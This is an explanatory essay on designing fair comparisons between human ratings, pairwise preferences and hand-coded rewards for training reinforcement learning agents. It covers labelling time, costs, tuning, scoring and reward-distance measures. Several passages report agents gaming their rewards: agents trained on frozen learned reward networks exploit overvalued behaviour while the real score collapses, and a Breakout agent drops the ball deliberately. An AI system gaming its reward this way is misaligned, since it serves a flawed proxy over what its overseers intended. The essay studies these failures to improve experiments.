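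Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The program learned more from each longer clip but less per frame. Two experimenters who both show 500 clips could therefore be giving people very different amounts to judge if their clips differ in length.

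If the experimenter pays people by the hour, equal money buys equal minutes for each method. If the experimenter pays the same price for every label, equal money buys equal numbers of labels, but at the speeds in White and colleagues' study, people giving preferences would earn 38% less per hour than people giving ratings.

People also spend time learning the tools and waiting for models to retrain. In the user study in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds and waited about two minutes after each one while the program retrained its models. A session with 21 minutes of feedback therefore lasted about 35 minutes, after half an hour of practice with the tools. If one method is harder to learn or involves longer waits, counting only minutes of feedback will understate the total time that method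 takes.

### When one answer produces many labels

The interactive tool in that study lets a person compare two groups of clips at once, and the program turns each answer into several preferences. This makes it unclear what counts as one label. Before testing the tool on people, the researchers simulated three ways of using 400 comparisons on six tasks, with five runs for each task and method:

| Method | Preferences from 400 comparisons | Average return compared with single pairs | Standardised return with preferences held equal |
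|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 400 | baseline | 0.58 |
| Groups suggested by the program | 1,209 | 41% higher (p = 0.11) | 0.00 |
| Groups found by exploring | 690 | 69% higher (p = 0.009) | 0.92 |

When all three methods used the same number of comparisons, both ways of comparing groups did better on average than single pairs, but only exploring had a significant advantage. When they used the same number of preferences instead, the suggested groups did significantly worse than single pairs (p = 0.035), and the advantage of exploring was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

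Both budgets, equal comparisons and equal preferences, are hard to defend. The suggested groups contained up to eight clips each, so a person might have to watch 16 clips rather than two for one comparison. Holding comparisons equal ignores this extra work, while holding preferences equal removes the main benefit of comparing groups, which is that one answer can produce several preferences. The simulated explorer also chose its groups by their true returns, which a person exploring real clips can only estimate by eye.

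Time is a better basis for an equal budget here, because it includes both the extra watching and the extra preferences. In the user study, ten people with experience in reinforcement learning gave 86.7% more preferences in 21 minutes with the interactive tool than with the pairwise one. Their error rate was also slightly lower (10.8% against 12.8%). Seven of the ten trained a better agent with the interactive tool, but the researchers note that the sample was too small for a significant result.

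Converting ratings into preferences can inflate the count much more. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) converted the human ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues into pairs. For Reacher, this gave an average of 9,900 pairs per person. Each person had rated about 100 clips, and 100 × 99 is 9,900, so the conversion presumably counted every pair twice, once in each order. At White and colleagues' speeds, 100 ratings take about 7 minutes, while 9,900 real preferences would take 19 hours. Matching the two arms by number of pairs would therefore give the preference arm far more human time.

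### What a hand-coded reward costs

A hand-coded reward mainly requires people's time to write, test and change it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

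The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and tries to be fed for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst comes back at random. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

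Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted one that did not describe the task correctly, meaning that for at least some positions of the food and water, an agent that maximised it would not have stayed fed for as long as it could. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and keep drinking.

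Booth and colleagues found a common cause for these mistakes. Most participants (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each state was, much as someone rating clips would. But the agent adds up the numbers over time, so a mildly good state that it can stay in may be worth more than an excellent one that it has to travel to. Only 30% of participants mentioned this during the session.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether rewards that work well with one learning algorithm work well with another. They took 107 rewards that participants had tried, all of which described the task correctly in its easier layouts, and used each to train agents with four algorithms. They then compared how each pair of algorithms ranked the rewards. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a reward's performance with one algorithm was a poor predictor of its performance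 with another.

With one of these rewards, an algorithm called DDQN accumulated 232,055 fed steps over all of training, while another called A2C accumulated only 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so luck had probably exaggerated it. When they repeated the training 30 times, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of roughly 139,000 and 15,000.

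Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues concluded that 15 of them (68%) had overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. They counted a reward as overfitted if another that the same person had tried beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps with any of three standard algorithms. That is a small margin, only four steps per episode over 5,000 episodes. Participants also had little reason to care about other algorithms, since they could win a bonus for the performance of the exact combination they submitted. The 68% is therefore better evidence of what people do when they are judged on one setup than of a mistake by the participants.

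In a comparison of training signals, a programmer may therefore spend their hours on a reward that works with only one algorithm. If they test the reward with DDQN and the experimenter then trains every arm with A2C, the hand-coded arm could lose much of the benefit of that work. The programmer should be able to test rewards with the same algorithm and settings as in the final comparison.

### Checking a reward against preferences

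Muslimani and colleagues tested a way to make the programmer's work easier. They asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a craft between two flags. Eight features of the landing were already programmed, and the participants chose a weight for each. To show what a good landing looked like, one of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of videos and chosen the better video in each. Participants could watch 15 of these pairs.

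After every change, participants saw the return that their current reward gave each video. Six of the 11 also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how often the reward agrees with the expert's choices. Without ties, it is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. A reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, and one that always agrees scores 1.

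Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they hadn't (p = 0.042). With standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the real difference could be much smaller or larger. Designers who saw the coefficient also found the work less demanding. They still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

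*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports an earlier study on a smaller task, in which 11 people chose between finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Seeing the coefficient made them 41% more successful at picking a reward that trained good agents, and 82% of them preferred having it. But choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than finding eight weights.

The coefficient can't be calculated without preferences, so using it makes the arms of a comparison harder to keep separate. If a programmer designs a reward by hand with its help, the time someone else spent labelling belongs in the hand-coded arm's budget. At White and colleagues' speed, 148 preferences take about 17 minutes, though whole landings would presumably take longer to judge than the clips in their study.

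Muslimani and colleagues also used the 148 preferences to learn the eight weights automatically. Agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with a loss based on the coefficient, and in 50% with the usual cross-entropy loss. The 70% rate was significantly better than designers achieved without the coefficient and similar to what other designers achieved with it, so a short labelling job replaced dozens of adjustments by specialists.

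The learned reward did not replace all of the programming, since it used the same eight hand-coded features. Agents trained on the game's default reward landed on the pad every time, but the experiment's budget does not include the hours spent developing that reward. This omission is common when researchers compare a new method with a simulator's default reward.

### Putting a price on the hours

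The programmer's time and the raters' time can be roughly compared by cost. Booth and colleagues paid participants $40 for a one-hour session. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. At these rates, $40 buys one hour of an expert's time or five and a half hours of labelling, which would yield roughly 4,700 ratings or 2,900 preferences at White and colleagues' speeds. A salaried engineer would probably cost more than $40 an hour, and raters would slow down long before five hours had passed.

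Computing can cost far more than labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that training one Atari agent cost about $25 and took about a day on rented hardware. A programmer who trained one such agent after each of 50 changes to the reward would spend $1,250 on computing, about 35 times the cost of 5,000 labels. Muslimani and colleagues' participants avoided this expense by checking their rewards against stored videos instead of training an agent each time. Computing prices and training methods have changed since 2017, so experimenters should redo this calculation with their own costs. They should include the failed versions of the reward, because the programmer arrived at the final version through them.

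### Information that people can't see

A hand-coded reward can use any variable in the simulator, including the robot's exact speed and the force at every joint, while a rater has to guess these from a second or two of video. If the agent trained on the hand-coded reward does better, it may be because the programmer had better information.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. In their robot tasks, they removed the standard reward's penalty for large joint forces, because people can't see those forces. In the Atari games, the learned reward could instead have used the score shown in the screen image it takes as input, so they covered the score with a black box, along with the speedometer in a driving game. An experimenter could also give people the missing information, for example by printing the robot's speed and effort next to the video.

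Whether to do either depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the purpose is to compare what people can express through code, ratings and preferences, everyone should have the same information. If it is to find out which method would work best in practice, access to exact measurements is a legitimate advantage of writing code, at least in a simulator. On a physical robot, the programmer may need extra sensors to get the same measurements, and these should count toward the budget.

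### Tuning

Every method has settings to choose, such as the size of the networks and how quickly they learn. White and colleagues used the same settings for ratings and preferences, taking them from earlier work on preferences. The settings for the user study came from Christiano and colleagues, and those for the simulated experiments came from a later benchmark. Sharing settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because other researchers had chosen these to suit preferences. If this affected the results, it probably put ratings at a disadvantage.

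In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) later examined how much the rating method could improve with better settings. They used simulated ratings, 1,000 for Walker and 2,000 each for Quadruped and Cheetah, and varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives some of the larger differences in average return.

| Setting | Task | Rating classes | Lower result | Higher result |
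|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (how each unit of the network responds to its input) | Cheetah | 2 | 130 | almost 300 |
| Learning rate (the size of each adjustment) | Walker | 2 | 356 | 639 |
| Learning rate | Walker | 6 | 415 | 791 |
| Dropout (how much of the network is switched off at random in training) | Quadruped | 2 | 161 | 350 |
| Assumed consistency of the rater, k | Quadruped | 6 | 228 | 478 |

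Each of these changes nearly doubled or more than doubled the result, with the same kind of label and the same loss. The best setting also depended on the other choices. On Walker, the learning rate that worked best with two rating classes gave 583 with six classes, while a slightly lower rate gave 791.

The results are preliminary, and Rose and colleagues call their paper a work in progress. They ran each dropout and learning-rate setting only three times, and some averages had standard errors above 100. Baseline scores also differed between experiments. On Cheetah with two classes, the method scored 130 in one experiment before they changed the activation function and 584 in another without dropout, presumably because other settings also differed. Someone who picks the highest score from tables like these will partly be selecting lucky runs.

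Even so, the differences are large enough to change the outcome of a comparison. On Cheetah, some of Rose and colleagues' scores for the rating method are above the 464 that Kharyal and colleagues reported for PEBBLE, a preference method, and others are below it. The two teams set up their experiments separately, so their scores may not be directly comparable, but an untuned rating method's score clearly isn't a reliable measure of how well the method can perform. Rose and colleagues did not tune a preference method, so their results can't show which of the two would be better after equal tuning.

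Equal tuning is hard to define. An experimenter can try the same number of combinations of settings in each arm, with the same number of runs for each combination. But the rating method has more settings than the preference method, according to Rose and colleagues, so 20 attempts cover a smaller share of its possible combinations. The weights of a hand-coded reward are settings too, and the designers in the Lunar Lander study tried dozens of combinations.

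Tuning can also use up labels. Rose and colleagues' experiments with dropout covered 72 combinations of settings and tasks, with three runs each. If every run had needed its own 1,000 or 2,000 ratings, the total would have been 360,000, or about 430 hours of work at White and colleagues' speed. Simulated raters made the experiments practical. An experimenter using human raters can collect one set of labels and reuse it to tune the learned reward, as Muslimani and colleagues did, but those labels come from clips recorded earlier and won't cover each agent's new behaviour.

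A second experiment by Muslimani and colleagues shows what can happen when only one arm gets this attention. They trained agents to drive in Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator whose default reward gives progress along the track a weight of 1.0. Using 1,429 preferences for faster laps, they learned a new value for this weight and left the rest of the reward unchanged. The learned weight was 7.0 with their own loss function and 0.5 with cross-entropy. The agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap with the weight of 7.0, 277.7 seconds with 0.5 and 276.0 seconds with the default.

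The learned reward with a weight of 7.0 was significantly better than the default. But a programmer who wanted faster laps could have tried 7.0 by hand. The preferences were also easy to write as code, since the researchers had labelled the pairs by comparing lap times. The experiment shows that their loss can find a good weight, but in a fair test against hand-coding, a programmer would have been able to tune the same weight for speed.

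### Choosing clips and timing the labels

The program learns more from some answers than others, so the choice of clips is part of the budget. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, then chose those on which their reward networks disagreed. In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues also chose pairs by disagreement when collecting preferences. For ratings, they chose the clip whose predicted reward varied most between networks.

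These two rules can select quite different clips. Suppose one network predicts returns of 10 and 9 for two clips, a second predicts 20 and 19, and a third predicts 30 and 29. All three predict a higher return for the first clip, so a person's preference between the two would add little. But the predictions for each clip vary widely, so a program collecting ratings might select either one. That variation may not matter, because White and colleagues' rating procedure ignores the overall level and scale of the rewards. An experimenter who wants to compare the labels alone can avoid this problem by choosing clips at random for both arms.

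The timing of the labels matters too. On robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons before the agent had learned anything, then gradually asked less often, halving the rate by two million steps. When they instead collected all the labels at the start, the learned reward often failed once the agent began to behave in new ways. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

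In White and colleagues' user study, people gave all their labels in the first half hour of training, so how much of the agent's progress they saw depended on how many steps the computer ran in that time. On a faster machine, the same person would have judged later and probably better behaviour. Both arms had this limitation, but it might not have affected them equally. After five minutes, the rating arm would have had about 70 labels and the preference arm about 44, which may be one reason why ratings produced faster early gains.

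Early training can differ between the arms in other ways. Rose and colleagues' agents spent their first 32,000 steps exploring, rewarded for trying unfamiliar behaviour, so that raters would have a variety of clips. An agent trained on a hand-coded reward doesn't need clips, so researchers could easily leave out this phase and end up comparing agents that had explored with agents that hadn't. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward network on its first labels before the agent began to learn from it.

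If every method gets the same number of simulated steps, those that learn a reward use more computing, because they have to train the reward networks as well as the agent. A hand-coded reward takes almost no computing to evaluate, so if an experimenter gives each method the same amount of computing instead, the hand-coded one gets more steps. Steps are the better budget when each one is expensive, as on a physical robot that wears out and needs supervision. In a simulator, where the main costs are hardware and electricity, it makes more sense to equalize computing.

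### Comparisons of language models

Researchers who train language models on preferences have run into the same difficulties. DPO trains a model directly on stored preferences. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, needs a learned reward to score new answers that the model writes. PPO takes more computing than DPO and has more settings to get wrong. By early 2024, many of the best results on academic tests came from DPO and similar methods.

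Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO had often done badly because of how people ran it. They identified three details that mattered, including large batches of examples, and with these PPO beat DPO in all their dialogue and programming tests. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found PPO better, but by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data improved some results by up to 8%, so researchers who changed both the data and the algorithm could easily attribute the data's effect to the algorithm.

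Later audits found weak baselines in work on reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested models under the same conditions and found that most reinforcement learning methods brought much smaller gains than their developers had claimed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, found that many of the seven popular papers they examined reported lower scores for the original models than other evaluations did. In those papers, the new method appeared to improve on the original model partly because the original had been tested badly.

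### Which budget to hold equal

The right budget depends on whether the experimenter is comparing the information in the labels, the complete methods, or the options open to a team with limited money.

To compare the information in ratings and pairwise preferences, the experimenter should give both groups of labellers the same clips and the same amount of time. At White and colleagues' speeds, one group could rate 200 stored clips in about 14 minutes, while the other made 124 comparisons between the same clips. Both groups should get equally careful instructions, and the experimenter should put equal effort into tuning the procedure that turns each kind of label into a reward. Reporting the results after equal numbers of labels also helps, because a better tool could change the labelling speeds. A hand-coded reward doesn't belong in this comparison because it doesn't come from judgements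 of clips.

To compare complete methods, the experimenter should fix the human time, the simulated steps and the compute for tuning. Human time should include instructions, practice and waiting. Clips, schedules and settings can then differ between methods. Under this rule, a hand-coded arm in White and colleagues' study would have given programmers 30 minutes to write and test a reward for Cheetah. That would have been a fairer comparison than using the simulator's finished reward, though the experimenter would still have to report that the programmers were specialists and the raters were not. Every arm also needs the same number of final runs, because extra runs raise the best score.

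A team deciding what to pay for should fix only the total cost and divide the money in whatever way suits each method. The total should use the prices the team would pay and leave out anything the team already has, such as a working reward or a stock of labelled clips. A team with a good simulator and an experienced programmer may therefore reach a different answer from a team with neither, even if their agents learn the same task.

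## The hand-coded reward as competitor and as measure

Experimenters often use a hand-coded reward both to train one agent and to score every agent in the comparison. That agent has an advantage because it was trained to maximize the score, while the others learned from people's judgements of what they wanted.

The hand-coded reward for Half Cheetah is forward speed minus 0.1 times an effort penalty, so it can rank a faster agent below a slower one. Suppose one agent averages a speed of 5.0 with an effort penalty of 4 per step, and another averages 5.2 with a penalty of 8. The first scores 4.6 per step and the second 4.4, a difference of 200 points over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the experimenter asked people to teach the robot to run as fast as possible, the second agent did the job better despite its lower score.

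Scoring each agent by its own reward removes the advantage but leaves the scores without a common scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari games. Either choice fits the same preferences, but the first makes the spread of rewards 20 times as large. So returns of 300 under one learned reward and 150 under another don't show which agent is better.

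### The design of Christiano and colleagues

Christiano and colleagues used the hand-coded reward both as a competitor and as the measure. On eight simulated robot tasks, they trained some agents on 700 human preferences, some on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated preferences, and some on the hand-coded reward itself. The simulated preferences always favoured the clip with the higher hand-coded reward. The researchers then scored every agent by that same reward.

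Their stated aim was "not to outperform but rather to do nearly as well" as the agents trained on the real reward. Using that reward as both competitor and measure does little harm to this aim. The test favours the agents trained on the real reward, so an agent that comes close without ever receiving it has passed a hard test. The double role becomes a problem when someone uses the same scores to argue that human feedback is a better or worse signal than a hand-coded reward.

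With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the real reward on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from, because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

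The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, for which human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to consider speed only if the robot was equally upright in both. The hand-coded reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for training. People were therefore teaching a slightly different goal from the hand-coded reward, and the robot scored higher on that reward when trained on their labels.

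Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels on seven Atari games. With only 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the real reward on BeamRider and Pong. They took longer to come near it on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels didn't learn to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

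Agents trained on human labels beat agents trained on the game's own reward in Enduro, a racing game in which players score by passing other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely passes one, so it rarely receives any reward. People tended to reward any progress towards passing, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. But Christiano and colleagues also note that DQN, a different learning algorithm, achieved comparable results with the game's own reward, so the human labels had made up for a weakness of one algorithm.

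The evidence on human feedback is thin. Each human result comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on robot tasks and three on Atari games. One of the researchers gave the feedback for Cheetah and Reacher. Contractors labelled the other tasks, following instructions from people who knew the real reward. For Hopper, for example, they were told to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right and to use its height to break ties. A new task would have no formula to base such instructions on, so human labels might match the researchers' intentions less closely.

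### Task information hidden in the environment

An agent can get information about the task from the simulator even if it never receives the hand-coded reward. In the standard Hopper task, an episode ends when the robot falls. An agent whose learned reward happens to be positive at every step will therefore learn to balance without any useful labels, while an agent whose learned reward happens to be negative at every step will learn to fall immediately. These early endings could favour one method over another by luck.

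This is why Christiano and colleagues replaced the early endings with a penalty. On Atari, they also stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or a game had ended, and on BeamRider they covered the number of enemy ships as well as the score. If the score stayed visible in a comparison of ratings and preferences, the two methods might look equally good regardless of label quality.

Leaving such information in mainly helps the agents that learn from people, since the agent trained on the hand-coded reward already receives the task's reward directly. But removing it can also hurt the agents that learn from people. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) made similar changes in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which combined preferences with recordings of an expert player. In Seaquest, their agents never learned to bring the submarine to the surface for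 air. Running out of air ended the game and brought a small penalty, but staying underwater left more time to shoot enemies, which outweighed the penalty. If an experimenter removes the normal endings only for the agents with learned rewards, the comparison also measures the effect of the endings, so all the agents should train in the same modified environment.

The changes also affect the measure. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for joint forces, so their robot scores are on a different scale from scores under the standard reward and do not belong in the same table.

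### Goals without a standard reward

Christiano and colleagues also taught Hopper to do backflips. The researchers themselves gave 900 preferences in less than an hour, and from these the agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat. There was no hand-coded reward for training a competing agent or measuring performance.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, supplies a competitor in a footnote. The team spent two hours writing this reward for a backflip:

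$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here b is the robot's backward rotation speed, h is its height, v measures how strongly the motors drive the joints, and s is its backward speed. If v and s are zero, a rotation speed of 4 gives a reward of 5.2 per step at a height of 1 and 5.8 at a height of 1.5. The formula therefore rewards spinning backwards, especially high up. It has no term for landing upright, though the agent presumably has to land well enough to jump again.

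An agent trained on this formula did learn to backflip, but OpenAI considered the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on preferences. The same team wrote the formula, gave the preferences and judged the results, and the post shows one animation of each with no scores. The comparison is good evidence that people can teach a backflip quickly without writing a formula, but much weaker evidence that preferences beat a carefully written reward, since two hours may not be enough to write a good one.

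Scoring both agents with the hand-written formula wouldn't settle which is better, because the formula measures how fast and how high the robot spins, and the team's complaint was about elegance. The problem is clearer in a second task, the game Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 preferences to train an agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. An agent that did this perfectly would score badly under the game's own reward.

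If a known reward function could have generated people's preferences, Christiano and colleagues scored agents with that function. Otherwise they stated the goal in words and had a person judge the behaviour. White and colleagues made the same division in their user study, where the backflip was the goal with no known reward function.

### A learned reward that rises while the score falls

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether an agent with a high return under a reward learned from people is doing what those people wanted. They took the reward network from their best run on each of nine Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen network had already learned from a full set of labels, so the new agent should have had an easier job than the original one.

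The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs that Ibarz and colleagues plotted for these three games, the return under the learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the network overvalued. When labelling continued during training, new labels could correct such errors as soon as the behaviour became common, and Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the game score.

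Human mistakes can't explain the failures, because a program generated the labels from the game score. One problem was that preferences don't reliably show how much better one clip is than another. The network also got the timing of some rewards slightly wrong, which an agent could exploit.

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on human preferences may get a low game score:

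- The reward network fits the labels badly.
- The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
- People make mistakes when they label clips.
- People want something other than what the game pays for.

The fourth happened in three of their games. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose because the restart gave it an easy hit. But on BeamRider, human labels worked better than simulated ones, probably because people encouraged useful behaviour that the score doesn't directly reward.

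A low game score is a fair criticism of the method if the experimenter wanted a high score, but not if the experimenter wanted whatever the labellers wanted, because the agent may have scored badly by learning a different goal. In Breakout, though, the labellers are unlikely to have wanted the agent to drop the ball, so a low score there is probably a fair criticism in either case.

### Scoring every agent under every objective

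An experimenter can reduce these problems by scoring every agent under every reward. The table uses invented numbers for a task like Half Cheetah. Each row is an agent, and each column is a reward used to score it.

| Agent trained on | Score: hand-coded reward | Score: reward learned from ratings | Score: reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded reward | **4,800** | 0.62 | 31 |
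| Ratings | 3,900 | **0.81** | 38 |
| Preferences | 4,100 | 0.70 | **52** |

The diagonal, in bold, gives each agent's score under the reward it trained on. These scores (4,800, 0.81 and 52) are on different scales, so they can't be compared with one another, but they can be used to check the training. Each is the highest in its column, as it should be if the agents learned to maximise their rewards. If the rating agent had scored only 0.65 in the ratings column, below the preference agent, its learning algorithm would have failed, whatever the quality of the ratings.

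Scores in the same column share a scale, so an experimenter can rank them. The fairest comparison in each column is between the two agents that didn't train on that column's reward. In the hand-coded column, the preference agent beats the rating agent by 4,100 to 3,900. In the ratings column, the preference agent beats the hand-coded agent by 0.70 to 0.62. In the preferences column, the rating agent beats the hand-coded agent by 38 to 31.

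In this example, people favour the agents trained on human judgements, whether they rate videos or compare pairs. The hand-coded reward is the only independent measure for comparing ratings with preferences, and a gap of 200 points could easily be chance if each number comes from a few runs. As a training signal, the hand-coded reward ranks first if we look only at the first column and last if we look only at the third.

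If one agent instead came first in all three columns, the choice of measure would hardly matter. If the rating agent scored 0.81 in its own column but only 900 in the first, it might have exploited its reward, as in the experiment with frozen networks, or the raters might have wanted something the formula doesn't measure. The table can't show which explanation is right, so the experimenter has to watch the agent.

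Averaging across a row is a mistake because the column with the largest numbers would dominate the average. Rescaling each column helps a little. If an agent that moves at random scores 300 under the hand-coded reward, the experimenter can set 300 to 0 and 4,800 to 1. The preference agent then scores (4,100 − 300)/(4,800 − 300) = 0.84, and the rating agent scores 0.80. But averaging the rescaled scores still assumes that the three objectives matter equally.

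The learned rewards in the columns should also be separate from the ones used in training. An agent that has found an error in its own reward network will get a high score from that network. The experimenter can fit a second reward to new labels for clips from all three finished agents and use it only for scoring. The ratings column then measures more accurately what raters think of each agent.

### Two versions of the same benchmark

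The scores in the hand-coded column are comparable only if the same program computes all of them. Researchers have broken this rule for years on Meta-World, a popular set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's developers had at some point replaced the original reward functions, now called V1, with a second set, V2, and that later papers mixed results from both.

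The two sets of rewards have very different scales. On the task of picking up an object and placing it somewhere else, V1 gives up to about 1,200 per step and V2 gives up to 10, so returns under V1 can't be compared with returns under V2. Most researchers who use Meta-World report success rates instead, which run from 0 to 100% with either set, so it is easy to miss that the agents trained on different rewards.

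McLean and colleagues retrained several methods for teaching one agent many tasks, with ten runs for each method and reward. The table gives success rates for three of the methods on a set of ten tasks, next to the figures from a comparison Hendawy and colleagues published in 2024.

| Method | Published | Retrained on V1 | Retrained on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
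| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published figures, MOORE is 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization, but when both train on V2, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead. Soft Modularization's published figure is almost identical to its new V1 result, so the original comparison apparently used the old reward, V1, for Soft Modularization and the new one, V2, for MOORE.

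All the methods in this experiment did better with V2. McLean and colleagues think this is because V2 gives rewards of similar size on every task, which makes it easier for a single agent to predict its future rewards on all of them. The version doesn't matter for every algorithm, though. With MAML, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, they found no statistical difference between V1 and V2.

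Some researchers had noticed the change earlier. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) explains that its baseline results differ from those in the original paper because Meta-World's developers had rewritten many of the rewards after users reported problems.

A statement such as "preferences reached 90% of the hand-coded reward's performance" is incomplete without the version of the reward, because a new version changes both the training of the agent trained on the hand-coded reward and any simulated labels that a program derives from it. McLean and colleagues advise researchers to report the version and run their own baselines instead of copying numbers from earlier papers.

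### Comparing rewards without training an agent

A low score for an agent trained on a learned reward may come from a bad reward or from bad training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, also point out that an agent can score well even when its learned reward is bad. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

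Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a measure that compares two rewards directly. It works on transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next, and has three stages.

First, the program removes differences that can't change the best policy. A designer might add a bonus for each step towards the goal and subtract the same amount for each step back. These bonuses can speed up learning, but they cancel out when the agent wanders around, so an agent gains nothing overall by collecting them. The program estimates their effect from each reward's averages over random transitions and corrects for it. Next, it takes a sample of transitions and calculates both corrected rewards for each one. Finally, it calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of numbers and converts it into a distance:

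$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the distance doesn't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or when a constant or bonuses of this kind are added to it. EPIC can therefore compare a hand-coded reward with a learned one even though their scales are unrelated.

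Gleave and colleagues tested it on a simulated maze with a known reward. One network learned from exact reward values, which resemble very fine ratings, and another learned from preferences. Both sets of labels were simulated. Measured on transitions from random movement, the first network's reward was 0.036 from the true reward and the second's was 0.069. Two rewards learned from expert demonstrations were much further away, at 0.57 and 0.78. New agents trained on the two close rewards scored −5.5 and −5.6, near the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on the two distant rewards scored −27 and −31.

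The result depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on random movement, which seldom reached that spot, and nearly zero on an expert's movement. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30. With a mixture of random and expert movement, the distance rose to 0.40. An experimenter should therefore sample a wide range of plausible behaviour, including clips from all the trained agents.

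The first stage is also a problem for learned rewards because it combines states that may never follow each other in the real task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. Part of the measured distance can then come from situations that no agent will meet.

EPIC also has a theoretical weakness. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward, but the limit grows with the size of the reward values. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC and similar measures don't satisfy a stricter condition, under which a small distance would mean losing only a small share of the return at stake.

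For example, suppose two rewards both give 100 for heads and −100 for tails on a coin toss the agent can't influence. The first also adds 1 if the agent turns left and subtracts 1 if it turns right, and the second does the reverse. Their correlation is 0.9998 because the coin toss causes almost all the variation in both, so the distance between them is about 0.01. But the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

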